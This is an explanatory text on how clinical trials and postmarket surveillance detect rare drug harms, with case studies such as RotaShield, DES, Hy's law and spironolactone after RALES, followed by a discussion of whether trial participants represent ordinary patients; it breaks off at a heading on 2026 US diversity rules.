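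| People who take the drug | Chance of seeing a 1 in 100 harm | Chance of seeing a 1 in 1,000 harm | Chance of seeing a 1 in 10,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,500 | Over 99% | 78% | 14% |
| 3,000 | Over 99% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% |

Doctors might dismiss one case of a harm as a coincidence and suspect the drug only after seeing three. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 people, a trial would need to give the drug to about 6,300 people.

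### Harms that also occur without the drug

When a harm such as a heart attack also occurs without the drug, investigators have to compare rates. Suppose 1 in 1,000 patients on placebo have a heart attack during a trial and the drug doubles that to 2 in 1,000. Investigators would need about 23,500 patients per arm to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, by the same formula they use to plan for benefits. With 3,000 per arm, they would expect three heart attacks on placebo and six on the drug, and the chance of a statistically significant result would be about 17%.

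Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, calculated the numbers for other risks:

| Increase in risk | Patients per arm if 1 in 1,000 have the event anyway | Patients per arm if 1 in 5,000 do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 23,511 | 117,697 |
| 3 times | 7,832 | 39,228 |
| 5 times | 2,934 | 14,707 |
| 10 times | 1,059 | 5,323 |

A modest increase in a common disease can therefore escape notice even though it harms many people. In 2007 Nissen and Wolski pooled trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, from a starting rate of about 36 per 10,000. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculated that a single trial would have needed about 60,000 patients to detect that increase. European regulators suspended the drug and the FDA restricted it. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions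 in 2013, after experts re-examined a large trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks.

### How many people take a drug before approval

Regulators have agreed on minimum numbers of trial participants for drugs taken for more than six months to treat conditions that aren't life-threatening. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety for Drugs* (1995), the American edition of the ICH E1 guideline, calls for about 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. These numbers rest on evidence that most side effects first appear within a few months. The guideline acknowledges that trials will not characterize harms rarer than 1 in 1,000. It also applies the rule of three to the 100 people treated for a year, noting that a serious harm seen in none of them could still affect up to 3% of patients.

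Companies need to test the drug in more people if animal studies or related drugs suggest a late harm, or if the drug's benefit is small or shown only on a surrogate endpoint. EMA's *ICH E1 Population exposure* still lists the guideline as current, more than thirty years after regulators agreed on it.

Duijnhoven and colleagues counted the people who had taken each of 200 medicines before the European Union approved it between 2000 and 2010. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, repeated the count for 498 medicines approved from 2011 to 2023. The last column below applies the rule of three to their results.

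| Medicines | Median number of people | A harm nobody had could still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2000–2010 | 1,708 | 1 in 570 |
| For rare diseases, 2000–2010 | 438 | 1 in 150 |
| Standard, 2011–2023 | 1,787 | 1 in 600 |
| For rare diseases, 2011–2023 | 333 | 1 in 110 |

Even these numbers overstate how many patients were studied, because both teams included healthy volunteers who had taken a single dose. The median for all medicines together fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to below 900 in most years since 2017, partly because companies now develop more medicines for rare diseases and narrowly defined groups of patients.

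Bouwman and colleagues also report that the share of long-term medicines falling short of the minimums rose from 20% to 46%. Most of that rise comes from how the two teams treated missing data. Bouwman and colleagues had no usable six-month figure for 57 of 154 standard medicines and did not count these as meeting the minimum, whereas Duijnhoven and colleagues assumed that medicines with missing figures met it. Among medicines with a known figure, the share with at least 300 people treated for six months fell only from 92% in the earlier period to 86% in the later one.

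### How often new harms emerge

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Of these, 71 (32%) had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or a public safety announcement. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals, so most changed how doctors used a drug without ending its use.

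Safety events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval and among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline. But drugs that the agency reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as the others, so a quick review did not by itself signal danger. A drug can also have no safety events because nobody looks hard for its harms.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval (69%) had a later safety action, the first at a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were additions to the ordinary list of warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count, so their lower percentage isn't comparable.

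### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Each year in the late 1990s, it put about 50,000 American children in hospital and killed about 20, and it killed an estimated 600,000 worldwide. In August 1998 the FDA licensed the first vaccine against it, Wyeth's RotaShield.

*Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that researchers had tested several candidate vaccines in 27 trials. Five of the 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of the 4,633 infants on placebo had intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. If the vaccines did not affect the risk of intussusception, chance alone would put at least five of the six cases in the larger, vaccinated group 39% of the time.

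The trials therefore couldn't settle whether there was a risk, and *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* notes that researchers had not designed them to. The package insert still listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and federal advisers recommended watching for it. Staff also added a search term for it to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports from doctors, manufacturers and families.

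By July 7, 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception in infants given the rotavirus vaccine. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* shows why these reports were hard to interpret. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and about 51 in 100,000 infants normally have an intussusception each year, so chance alone would produce about 15 cases in the week after a dose (1,500,000 × 0.00051 × 7 ÷ 365). Twelve of the 15 reported infants had become ill within that week, but doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number could have been higher than chance would produce.

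CDC then looked at two other sources. At a large California health plan, the rate of intussusception in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants of similar age, but this estimate was based on a single case, and the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, five vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, all within two weeks of a dose. Neither source was conclusive, but both were consistent with the reports. In July, CDC advised doctors to postpone the vaccine until November, which carried little risk because the rotavirus season was still months away in most of the country.

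Larger investigations found that the risk was 20 to 30 times higher in the two weeks after the first dose. The vaccine caused one or two cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, and Wyeth withdrew it that October.

The trials could hardly have revealed a risk of that size. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself, so it would have caused about one case among them. All five cases in the vaccinated group came after a second or third dose, while most of the risk came after the first. Some or even all of those five cases may have had other causes, so officials may have been lucky that the cases gave them a reason to watch for the right problem.

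### The trial of 70,000 infants

Merck was already testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, in Phase II. To find out whether it carried the same risk, the company ran a placebo-controlled trial in about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, most of them Merck employees, explain the design in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (2008).

Even with 60,000 infants, the researchers expected only eight cases of intussusception in the weeks after vaccination if RotaTeq was harmless. Eight cases are too few to rule out a small increase in risk, so they set two conditions:

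1. An independent safety board would learn which group each affected infant belonged to, and could stop the trial whenever the excess in the vaccine group became statistically significant. Six cases on the vaccine and none on placebo would have been enough.
2. At the end, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk had to lie at or below 10. If it didn't after 60,000 infants, Merck would enrol another 10,000 at a time, up to 100,000.

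The researchers left out the usual correction for repeated looks at the data because they preferred a false alarm to a missed danger. In their simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of triggering a stop, while a vaccine as risky as RotaShield had an 85% to 91% chance.

The researchers also made extra cases easier to notice. They gave the first dose at 6 to 12 weeks of age, when intussusception is naturally uncommon. Staff contacted every family 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed the follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. Because so few cases were expected, missing even two or three could have changed the result.

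Merck needed the extra 10,000 infants. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases of intussusception among 34,035 vaccinated infants and five among 34,003 on placebo within 42 days of a dose. Adjusted for the trial's design, the relative risk was 1.6 (confidence interval 0.4 to 6.4). Hospital admissions and emergency visits for the rotavirus types the vaccine targeted were 94.5% lower in the vaccinated group, and the FDA licensed the vaccine in February 2006.

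The trial made a risk like RotaShield's very unlikely, but it couldn't exclude a smaller one. Studies in other countries later suggested a smaller risk, and in 2010 the FDA began its own study, according to *Risk of Intussusception after Rotavirus Vaccination* (Yih, 2013). The researchers used health plan records covering more than 500,000 first doses and compared each infant's risk soon after vaccination with the same infant's risk at other times, so differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated families couldn't distort the result. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) puts the risk at about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses, roughly a tenth of RotaShield's. At that rate, the expected number of extra cases among the 34,000 vaccinated infants in Merck's trial would have been about half a case.

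Doctors still use the vaccine. If 4 million infants received it in a year, it would cause about 60 intussusceptions, whereas rotavirus used to put 50,000 children in hospital.

### Harms that take years to appear

A larger trial still misses a harm that begins after the trial ends. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to millions of pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer reported on eight young women in Boston with cancer of the vagina, which doctors almost never saw at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer. The FDA warned against using DES in pregnancy later that year.

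About 1 in 1,000 of the daughters whose mothers took DES developed this cancer, usually in their late teens or twenties. In 1953, Dieckmann and colleagues published a placebo-controlled trial of DES in about 1,600 pregnant women. The half who took it would have had about 400 daughters. Even if the researchers had followed them all for 25 years, they would have had only about a one in three chance of seeing at least one case. The trial found that DES failed to prevent miscarriages, but doctors kept prescribing it for another 18 years.

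Herbst and colleagues needed only eight patients because they started with the disease and worked back to the drug. This works well when almost nobody gets the disease without the drug. DES also slightly raises the mothers' own risk of breast cancer, but researchers took longer to establish that because breast cancer is common anyway.

A more recent example is Picato, a gel for rough patches of sun-damaged skin that sometimes turn into cancer. Bouwman and colleagues report that 1,165 people used it for at most three days in trials before the EU approved it in 2012. A later trial followed 484 patients for three years and found skin cancer in 3.3% of those who had used Picato and 0.4% of those who had used another treatment. This trial was smaller than the original programme but lasted long enough to detect the harm. The gel left the European market in 2020. The international minimums wouldn't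 have helped, because they apply only to drugs for long-term use.

Companies often let participants keep taking a drug after a trial ends, without a control group. FDA statisticians have pointed out that the resulting data help mainly with events that rarely occur naturally, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction.

### Hy's law

Investigators can sometimes predict a rare harm from a milder, more common one. A drug that destroys a few people's livers usually causes less severe liver injury in many more. The liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman observed that at least one in ten patients died when a drug damaged their liver cells badly enough to cause jaundice. The FDA turned this observation into a screening test called Hy's law.

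The test combines two blood measurements. Damaged liver cells leak an enzyme called ALT, but many safe drugs raise ALT a little, so a high level alone proves little. Bilirubin is a waste product that the liver removes from the blood. Because the liver has a lot of spare capacity, bilirubin builds up only when much of the organ has stopped working. Under the FDA's 2009 guidance, a patient is a Hy's law case if:

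- ALT, or the similar enzyme AST, is at least three times the upper limit of normal
- Bilirubin is more than twice the upper limit, without signs of a blocked bile duct
- Doctors can find no other cause, such as viral hepatitis

Mild rises in ALT should also be more common on the drug than in the control group. The rate of liver failure or death is then likely to be at least a tenth of the rate of Hy's law cases.

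No patients in the trials of troglitazone, a diabetes drug, had liver failure, but two of about 2,500 had both jaundice and very high levels of ALT, a liver enzyme. If one in ten such patients develops liver failure, the drug would cause it in about 1 in 12,500 of the people who take it. The FDA approved troglitazone in 1997, and its maker withdrew it in 2000 after patients died of liver failure. The FDA was more cautious with ximelagatran, a drug to prevent blood clots, and declined to approve it in 2004 after about 1 in 200 patients in its long-term trials had high levels of both ALT and bilirubin.

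Hy's law lets a trial detect a risk about ten times rarer than it otherwise could. If none of 3,000 patients is a Hy's law case, the rule of three puts the rate of such cases below 1 in 1,000, which suggests that liver failure affects fewer than about 1 in 10,000. The factor of ten is a rough average from past drugs, and the method fails if the injury develops after the trial ends or if investigators test patients' blood too rarely to catch it. For most other organs, nobody has found a warning sign this useful.

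### Monitoring after approval

In Phase IV, the oldest source of evidence is spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send when they suspect that a drug has caused harm. FDA analysts look for harms that are reported unusually often with a particular drug. If liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about one drug and 0.2% of the reports about all others, they have a reason to investigate. But they can't calculate the risk from these reports, because they don't know how many people took the drug or how many cases went unreported. News coverage can also produce a surge of reports.

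The main weakness of spontaneous reporting is that somebody has to suspect the drug. When a 68-year-old has a heart attack after three years on a tablet, the doctor will probably blame age, smoking or cholesterol. Duijnhoven and colleagues argue that spontaneous reports can reveal rare side effects but not an increase in a common disease that takes years to develop. The EU began applying revised standards for handling safety reports on March 18, 2026, according to *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on Safety Data Management reaches Step 4*, but better handling doesn't help when nobody thinks to report a case.

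The FDA's Sentinel system uses insurance claims and medical records covering many millions of Americans, so it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting that a drug caused an illness. The records stay with the insurers and health systems, which run the FDA's analysis on their own data and return only summary results. Because the records show who took a drug as well as who became ill, analysts can calculate how often people who took it became ill. The RotaTeq study used the pilot version, Mini-Sentinel.

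Sentinel has weaknesses too. Billing codes can be wrong, so the RotaTeq researchers had to check infants' medical records. Americans often change insurers, so it is hard to follow them for 20 years. Patients in Sentinel's data also weren't randomly assigned to treatments, so analysts can adjust only for the differences between patients that they can measure.

The FDA can also require companies to run further studies. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that 97 of the 110 new drugs approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one such requirement. But Duijnhoven and colleagues cite an American review that found companies were often slow to start or finish these studies. Even a finished study can reveal little about a drug's harms if it has no comparison group. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements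 in Korea* examined 24 such studies. In one of them, 7.5% of patients had a serious adverse event, and nobody could tell how many would have had one without the drug.

In June 2025 the European Medicines Agency concluded that semaglutide, the diabetes and obesity drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, can in rare cases cause a loss of blood flow to the optic nerve. This can lead to sudden and often permanent loss of vision in one eye. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported that the EU product information would change. Several large observational studies had suggested that the drug roughly doubles the risk, adding about one case for every 10,000 people treated for a year.

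The FDA had first approved semaglutide more than seven years earlier. To detect this doubling in a one-year trial, researchers would have needed about 235,000 people per arm. One of the largest trials of the drug enrolled 17,600 people and followed them for just over three years on average, so it would have produced only about three extra cases. Patient records provide less certain evidence than a trial would, because diabetes raises the risk of this condition and people with worse diabetes may be more likely to take semaglutide. The agency's response seems proportionate. It kept the drug on the market and told patients to seek help quickly if they lost vision, and to stop taking it if doctors confirmed the diagnosis.

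### Larger trials or earlier access

Regulators could require every drug to be tested in 30,000 people instead of 3,000, which would lower the rate of harm that could go unseen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. But patients would wait longer, and companies would abandon some useful drugs because of the cost.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends mostly on how much good the drug does. Suppose 100,000 patients would take a new drug in its first year, and an undiscovered harm would kill 1 in 10,000 of them, or 10 people. If the drug prevents 5 deaths per 1,000 patients, a year's delay would result in 500 deaths that the drug would have prevented, so waiting would do far more harm than good. If the drug is merely a more convenient version of an existing tablet, the delay would cause no deaths and might prevent those 10.

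Duijnhoven and colleagues thought that most patients, doctors and companies would not accept larger trials in general. They proposed instead that, for drugs meant for long-term use, 1,000 to 1,500 people take the drug for an extended period before approval, rather than the 100 now required for a year. With 1,000 people treated for a year, the largest risk that could go unseen in that time would fall from 3% to 0.3%. This seems worthwhile, since companies already enrol about that many people and would mainly have to treat them for longer.

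The size of Merck's trial was justified because the company had a specific danger to rule out and planned to give the vaccine to healthy infants. In the United States, doctors could also treat most rotavirus infections with fluids. The balance of risk and benefit was very different in poor countries. If rotavirus killed 600,000 of the roughly 130 million children born each year, it killed about 46 in every 10,000. A vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would save 23 lives for every one or two cases of intussusception that RotaShield caused, so it would have been worth using even if every case had been fatal. RotaShield would have taken years to reach those children and might have worked less well there, so nobody knows how many died because it was withdrawn.

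India later took a middle course with its own rotavirus vaccine, Rotavac. The trials before licensing were too small to assess the risk of intussusception, so researchers monitored it in three states while the government introduced the vaccine there. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports no increase in intussusception within 21 days of a dose. When a product has a large and well-established benefit, monitoring the rollout is usually better than delaying it for a much larger trial, but only if researchers are ready to count cases when the first patients receive the product.

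## Who takes part in trials and whether the results hold for other patients

A bigger trial makes rare harms easier to detect, but it doesn't help if the patients most at risk aren't in it. Suppose the blood pressure drug damages the kidneys of 5% of people who already have kidney disease and of almost nobody else. If the protocol excludes people with kidney disease, the sponsor could enrol 30,000 patients and the drug would still look safe. Doctors would discover the problem only after prescribing the drug to people with kidney disease.

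### How a trial population narrows

Most patients never get the chance to join a trial. Suppose a region has 10,000 people with high blood pressure, of whom 2,000 attend a participating clinic. Perhaps 1,000 of those meet the eligibility rules, which usually set limits on age, kidney function, other illnesses and other medicines. If 300 agree to join, the trial has recruited 3% of the region's patients. These 300 probably live near a large hospital, have time for extra appointments and can follow a long consent form, which is harder for someone with dementia or little English. They differ from the patients who later take the drug, just as the first users of a new AI model differ from later users.

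Some trials also have a run-in period, in which everyone takes the drug or a placebo for a few weeks before random assignment. Researchers then drop the people who miss tablets or feel ill. PARADIGM-HF, a 2014 trial, compared a new heart failure drug with an older one. About 10,500 patients began its run-in, in which they took each drug in turn, and about 8,400 went on to random assignment. Such a trial underestimates how often patients new to the drug will have side effects, because it leaves out people who felt ill on the drug during the run-in.

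Sponsors have good reasons to be selective. ACRP's *FDA Urges Industry to Broaden Clinical Trial Diversity Efforts* (2019) explains that trials often exclude people with poor kidney function or certain other illnesses because an experimental drug might be more likely to harm them. Choosing similar patients also lowers costs, because a trial needs fewer patients when their results vary less. If stricter rules cut the standard deviation from 15 points to 12, the blood pressure trial would need about 90 patients per arm instead of 140. Frail patients are also more likely to drop out, or to die of something the drug can't prevent, and both make a benefit harder to detect.

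But strict eligibility rules slow recruitment, and some achieve very little. In 2021 Liu and colleagues used the records of American lung cancer patients to imitate ten completed trials, but with looser criteria. Dropping the rules that made little difference more than doubled the number of eligible patients, and the drugs' apparent effect on survival was no smaller.

### Who is missing

In the trials behind the 53 new drugs the FDA approved in 2020, 30% of participants were 65 or older, 56% were women, 8% were Black and 11% were Hispanic, according to the agency's summary. Such averages can mislead because some of those drugs were for diseases that mainly affect women, such as breast cancer. Jin and colleagues found that women made up only 38% of participants in heart and circulation trials completed between 2010 and 2017.

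The most useful way to judge who takes part in a trial is to compare them with the people who have the disease. Black Americans make up about a fifth of multiple myeloma cases in the United States but under 5% of participants in trials of the drugs used to treat it, partly because companies run many of those trials abroad. People with Parkinson's disease in Welsh general practices had an average age of 75, but none of the 14 Parkinson's trials examined in *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events* (Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues, 2022) had an average participant age above 68.

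People with several illnesses are often missing from trials altogether. *Observed and expected serious adverse event rates in randomised clinical trials* (Hanlon, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four studies that applied the entry rules of blood pressure trials to ordinary patients. In most comparisons, 50% to 100% of the patients would have been ineligible, even for trials designed for older people.

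Trials usually exclude pregnant women. Shields and Lyerly reported in 2013 that 95% of the industry-funded Phase IV trials they examined excluded them, although the drugs were already on sale. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025), sponsors and the FDA still generally keep pregnant women out of trials of new drugs and rely on voluntary registries of women who become pregnant during a study. Excluding pregnant women protects the fetus during the trial, but many more of them may take the drug after approval, and often nobody systematically records what happens to them.

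These gaps matter when patients left out of trials respond differently to the drug. In 2013, two decades after approving the sleeping pill zolpidem, the FDA halved the recommended dose for women because they clear the drug more slowly and could still be unfit to drive the next morning. The epilepsy drug carbamazepine can cause Stevens-Johnson syndrome, and the risk is much higher in people with a certain gene variant. The variant is common in parts of Asia but very rare in Europe, so a European trial would have been very unlikely to reveal the higher risk. Doctors can test for the variant, which makes it a better guide to risk than ethnicity.

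### Serious adverse events inside and outside trials

Researchers can check how typical trial participants are by counting their serious adverse events. These include emergency admissions and deaths from any cause, so a representative group should have about as many as other patients of the same age and sex.

Hanlon and colleagues (2021) compared 110 trials of blood pressure drugs with 56,036 people in Wales who had started similar drugs. The Welsh patients went to hospital as an emergency or died about four times as often as the trial results suggested. Trials restricted to people over 60 recruited less healthy participants, with a median of 0.18 events per person per year against 0.11 in the other trials. But ordinary patients of that age were even less healthy, and the gap between them and the trial participants was just as wide.

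The larger study of 2022 covered 483 trials and 21 diseases. For chronic lung disease, which was in the middle of the range, participants had 60% of the expected number of events. The figure was 46% for type 2 diabetes and 27% for dementia. In three diseases participants had more events than expected, but those estimates were very uncertain. When Hanlon and colleagues accounted for how many other illnesses people had, the gap narrowed but did not close.

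Some of the difference may have other causes. Trial participants may get better care, sponsors may fail to report some events, and the Welsh comparison group included people no doctor would have given the drug in question. These causes are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. The finding is good evidence that trial participants are healthier than other patients, but it doesn't show that the drugs work less well in other patients.

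### Spironolactone after RALES

Spironolactone is a cheap drug that blocks aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and get rid of potassium. The drug therefore raises potassium levels in the blood, and too much potassium can stop the heart. ACE inhibitors, which most people with heart failure already take, also raise potassium.

The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES) tested whether adding spironolactone would save lives in severe heart failure. Pitt, Zannad and colleagues (1999) report in *The Effect of Spironolactone on Morbidity and Mortality* that 822 patients received 25 mg a day and 841 received placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early because the benefit was so clear. Over an average of two years, 46% of the placebo group and 35% of the treated group died. NHS Scotland expresses this difference as one death prevented for every nine people treated.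 Dangerously high potassium was rare, occurring in 14 patients on spironolactone and 10 on placebo, according to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*.

RALES excluded anyone with a potassium level above 5.0 or a creatinine level above 2.5 mg/dL, a sign of poor kidney function, according to Pfizer's label for the drug. Participants had blood tests every four weeks for the first 12 weeks, every three months for the rest of the year and every six months after that. Their average age was 65, and 27% were women. In a later study of ordinary heart failure patients, the average age was 78 and half were women, according to *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission*.

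Doctors adopted the treatment quickly. Juurlink and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, linked prescriptions to hospital records for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 and over in Ontario. They concentrated on patients taking ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure:

| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
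|---|---|---|
| Taking spironolactone | 34 | 149 |
| Admitted with high potassium | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Died in connection with high potassium | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Juurlink and colleagues estimated that in 2001 there were 560 more hospital admissions for high potassium than expected, and 73 more deaths in hospital (confidence interval 27 to 120). If spironolactone caused all the extra admissions, it put about one in 13 of the additional users in hospital. In RALES, patients on the drug had only about one extra case of dangerously high potassium per 200 patients.

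In Ontario, neither deaths from all causes nor readmissions for heart failure fell significantly. This is weaker evidence against the drug than it appears, because only about 115 more patients in every 1,000 were taking it. Even if the drug cut their risk of death by 30%, as it did in RALES, total deaths would have fallen by only about 3.5%. The study also had no control group, and other changes in treatment, such as wider use of beta blockers, may have contributed to the rise in potassium.

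American doctors also prescribed spironolactone to patients whom the RALES trial would have excluded. Its use rose more than sevenfold after RALES, according to Giordano (2006) in *Spironolactone Therapy for Patients with Heart Failure*. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* reports that in 31% of cases the patient's creatinine or potassium was too high for the trial.

*Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, by Wei, Struthers and colleagues, covered everyone in the Tayside region of Scotland who received the drug between 1994 and 2007. Prescriptions rose sharply there too, but admissions for high potassium did not, and the researchers thought careful blood testing might be the reason. One of them, Tom Fahey, called the results reassuring for patients outside hospital, according to the University of Dundee. But about three-quarters of the heart failure patients who developed high potassium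 had earlier kidney test results that would have excluded them from RALES.

The two studies are compatible if the danger depends on which patients get the drug and how closely doctors monitor them. RALES tested spironolactone in strictly selected patients who had frequent blood tests, but many doctors prescribed it without the same selection or monitoring.

Later studies of people with kidney disease, whom RALES had largely excluded, support this. In *Long-Term Effects of Spironolactone on Kidney Function and Hyperkalemia-Associated Hospitalization*, users had 55 admissions for high potassium per 1,000 patients a year, compared with 19 among similar non-users, though death rates hardly differed. *Effect of spironolactone on cardiovascular and renal outcomes* reports that severe high potassium was 44% more common among users and death 23% more common, but stroke was 21% less common. Doctors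 chose who got the drug in both studies, so neither can establish whether these patients are better off with it.

### Relative and absolute effects

A relative effect compares two rates by division, and an absolute effect subtracts one from the other. If a drug cuts the rate of strokes from 10% to 8%, the relative reduction is 20% and the absolute reduction is 2 percentage points. The absolute effect matters most to patients, and it depends on how likely they were to have a stroke without the drug.

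Suppose the blood pressure drug prevents a fifth of strokes in both low-risk and high-risk patients, but over the same period causes serious kidney damage in 1% of low-risk patients and 5% of high-risk patients. High-risk patients make up 20% of the trial but 60% of the patients in an ordinary clinic.

| | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients | Trial | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have a stroke without the drug | 10% | 20% | 12% | 16% |
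| Avoid a stroke because of the drug | 2% | 4% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Suffer kidney damage because of the drug | 1% | 5% | 1.8% | 3.4% |

The trial's harm rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, and the clinic's is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.4%. If kidney damage is as bad as a stroke, the drug does more good than harm in the trial and slightly more harm than good in the clinic, even though it works equally well in both. The clinic's doctors could get a better balance of benefit and harm than the average in either group by giving the drug only to low-risk patients, but they would need separate results for low-risk and high-risk patients to know that.

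### Reweighting a trial's results

Statisticians can sometimes correct for an unrepresentative trial by reweighting it so that each type of patient counts in proportion to its share of the target population instead of its share of the trial. In the example, each low-risk participant would count as half a person (40% ÷ 80%) and each high-risk participant as three (60% ÷ 20%), which turns the trial's 1.8% into the clinic's 3.4%.

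Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few participants have a large influence on it. If 3,000 participants took the drug, the reweighted estimate would be only about as precise as one from 1,500 people who matched the clinic's patients.

Reweighting also assumes that, within each type of patient, the drug affects participants the same way it would affect everyone else. This can fail if participants differ from other patients in an unmeasured way, such as how reliably they attend blood tests. Hanlon and colleagues cite a study that reweighted a British register of psoriasis patients to resemble the participants in two trials. The people on the register still had a higher rate of serious adverse events, so the measurements had missed something that affected health. The drug's effect might still have been the same in both groups, but nobody could check that from the event rates.

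Weighting cannot correct for patients the trial left out completely. RALES had no participants with a creatinine above 2.5 at the start, so it has no results from such patients to weight.

### The case for trusting the trial

Many trial statisticians think worries about representativeness are exaggerated. The main purpose of a trial is to make a fair comparison, and a drug that lowers blood pressure by relaxing the arteries probably does so in people who would never have joined the trial.

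The evidence on benefits largely supports them. In 2021 the Blood Pressure Lowering Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 51 trials with nearly 360,000 participants. Lowering systolic pressure by 5 points cut major heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about 9% in people aged 55 to 64, 65 to 74 and 75 to 84. In people 85 and older, the estimated reduction was close to zero, but too uncertain to rule out the same 9% benefit.

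Claims that a drug works only in certain patients have a poor record. Wallach and colleagues reported in 2017 that only 46 of 117 such claims, drawn from 64 trials, had statistical support in the original trial. Other researchers had tried to confirm five of those 46 claims and confirmed none.

Believing a false claim about a group of patients can also harm those patients. A Canadian trial in 1978 suggested that aspirin prevented strokes in men but not in women, and the FDA then approved it for stroke prevention only in men. The agency extended the approval to women in 1998, after larger collections of trials had shown that aspirin helped both.

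It is usually sensible to assume that a drug's relative benefit applies to patients outside the trial unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Assuming the same about harms is much riskier, because they often depend on whether a patient has a weak organ or takes another medicine. Spironolactone may well have protected the hearts of patients in Ontario as effectively as those in the RALES trial while causing far more harm by raising their potassium.

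### Broader and simpler trials

Medical records cover the patients whom trials exclude, but they can't replace a randomized comparison. *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission* describes an attempt to reproduce RALES from such records. The researchers matched patients who took spironolactone with non-users who seemed equally likely to receive it. Just over 80% of the users survived the first year, as in RALES. But they died considerably more often than the matched non-users, probably because doctors had given the drug to people who were sicker in ways the records didn't capture.

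A pragmatic trial assigns treatments at random but otherwise resembles ordinary care. It excludes few patients, adds little testing and takes outcomes from routine records. The best-known example is RECOVERY, which began in British hospitals in March 2020. Almost any patient in hospital with COVID-19 could join, including pregnant women, unless a doctor thought a particular treatment unsuitable. Staff filled in a short online form, and the main outcome was death within 28 days.

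Within about 100 days the trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives:

| Patients at the start | Died on dexamethasone | Died on usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Without oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The last difference could be due to chance, but it gave doctors no reason to treat mild cases. A trial limited to ventilated patients would not have shown whether the treatment helped anyone else. This subgroup finding was more credible than most because the researchers had planned the comparison in advance and the benefit grew steadily with the severity of the illness.

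RECOVERY had no placebo, though this matters little when the endpoint is death. Its participants' average age was 66, while the median for British COVID-19 patients in hospital was about 73, so they weren't fully typical. RECOVERY's approach also suits established drugs such as dexamethasone better than new ones, whose first patients need close observation.

For new drugs, the FDA recommends widening eligibility as evidence accumulates. Its final guidance, *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025), covers age, sex, race, ethnicity, organ damage, disability and very low or high weight. According to King & Spalding, the agency wants sponsors to reconsider Phase II exclusions before Phase III and to stop automatically rejecting people who are elderly or take other medicines. As a sensible compromise, a trial could also start with low-risk patients and admit others after a planned safety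 review. A trial of spironolactone run this way could have admitted people with moderate kidney disease under close monitoring.

The law firm complains that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will tell a real difference between groups from chance. Representative enrolment won't solve that problem. If 8% of the 3,000 patients in the blood pressure trial are Black, each arm will have about 120 Black patients, and a measured benefit of 5 points in that group would have a margin of error of nearly 4 points. An estimate of the drug's effect on strokes in that group would be almost useless.

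### American diversity rules in 2026

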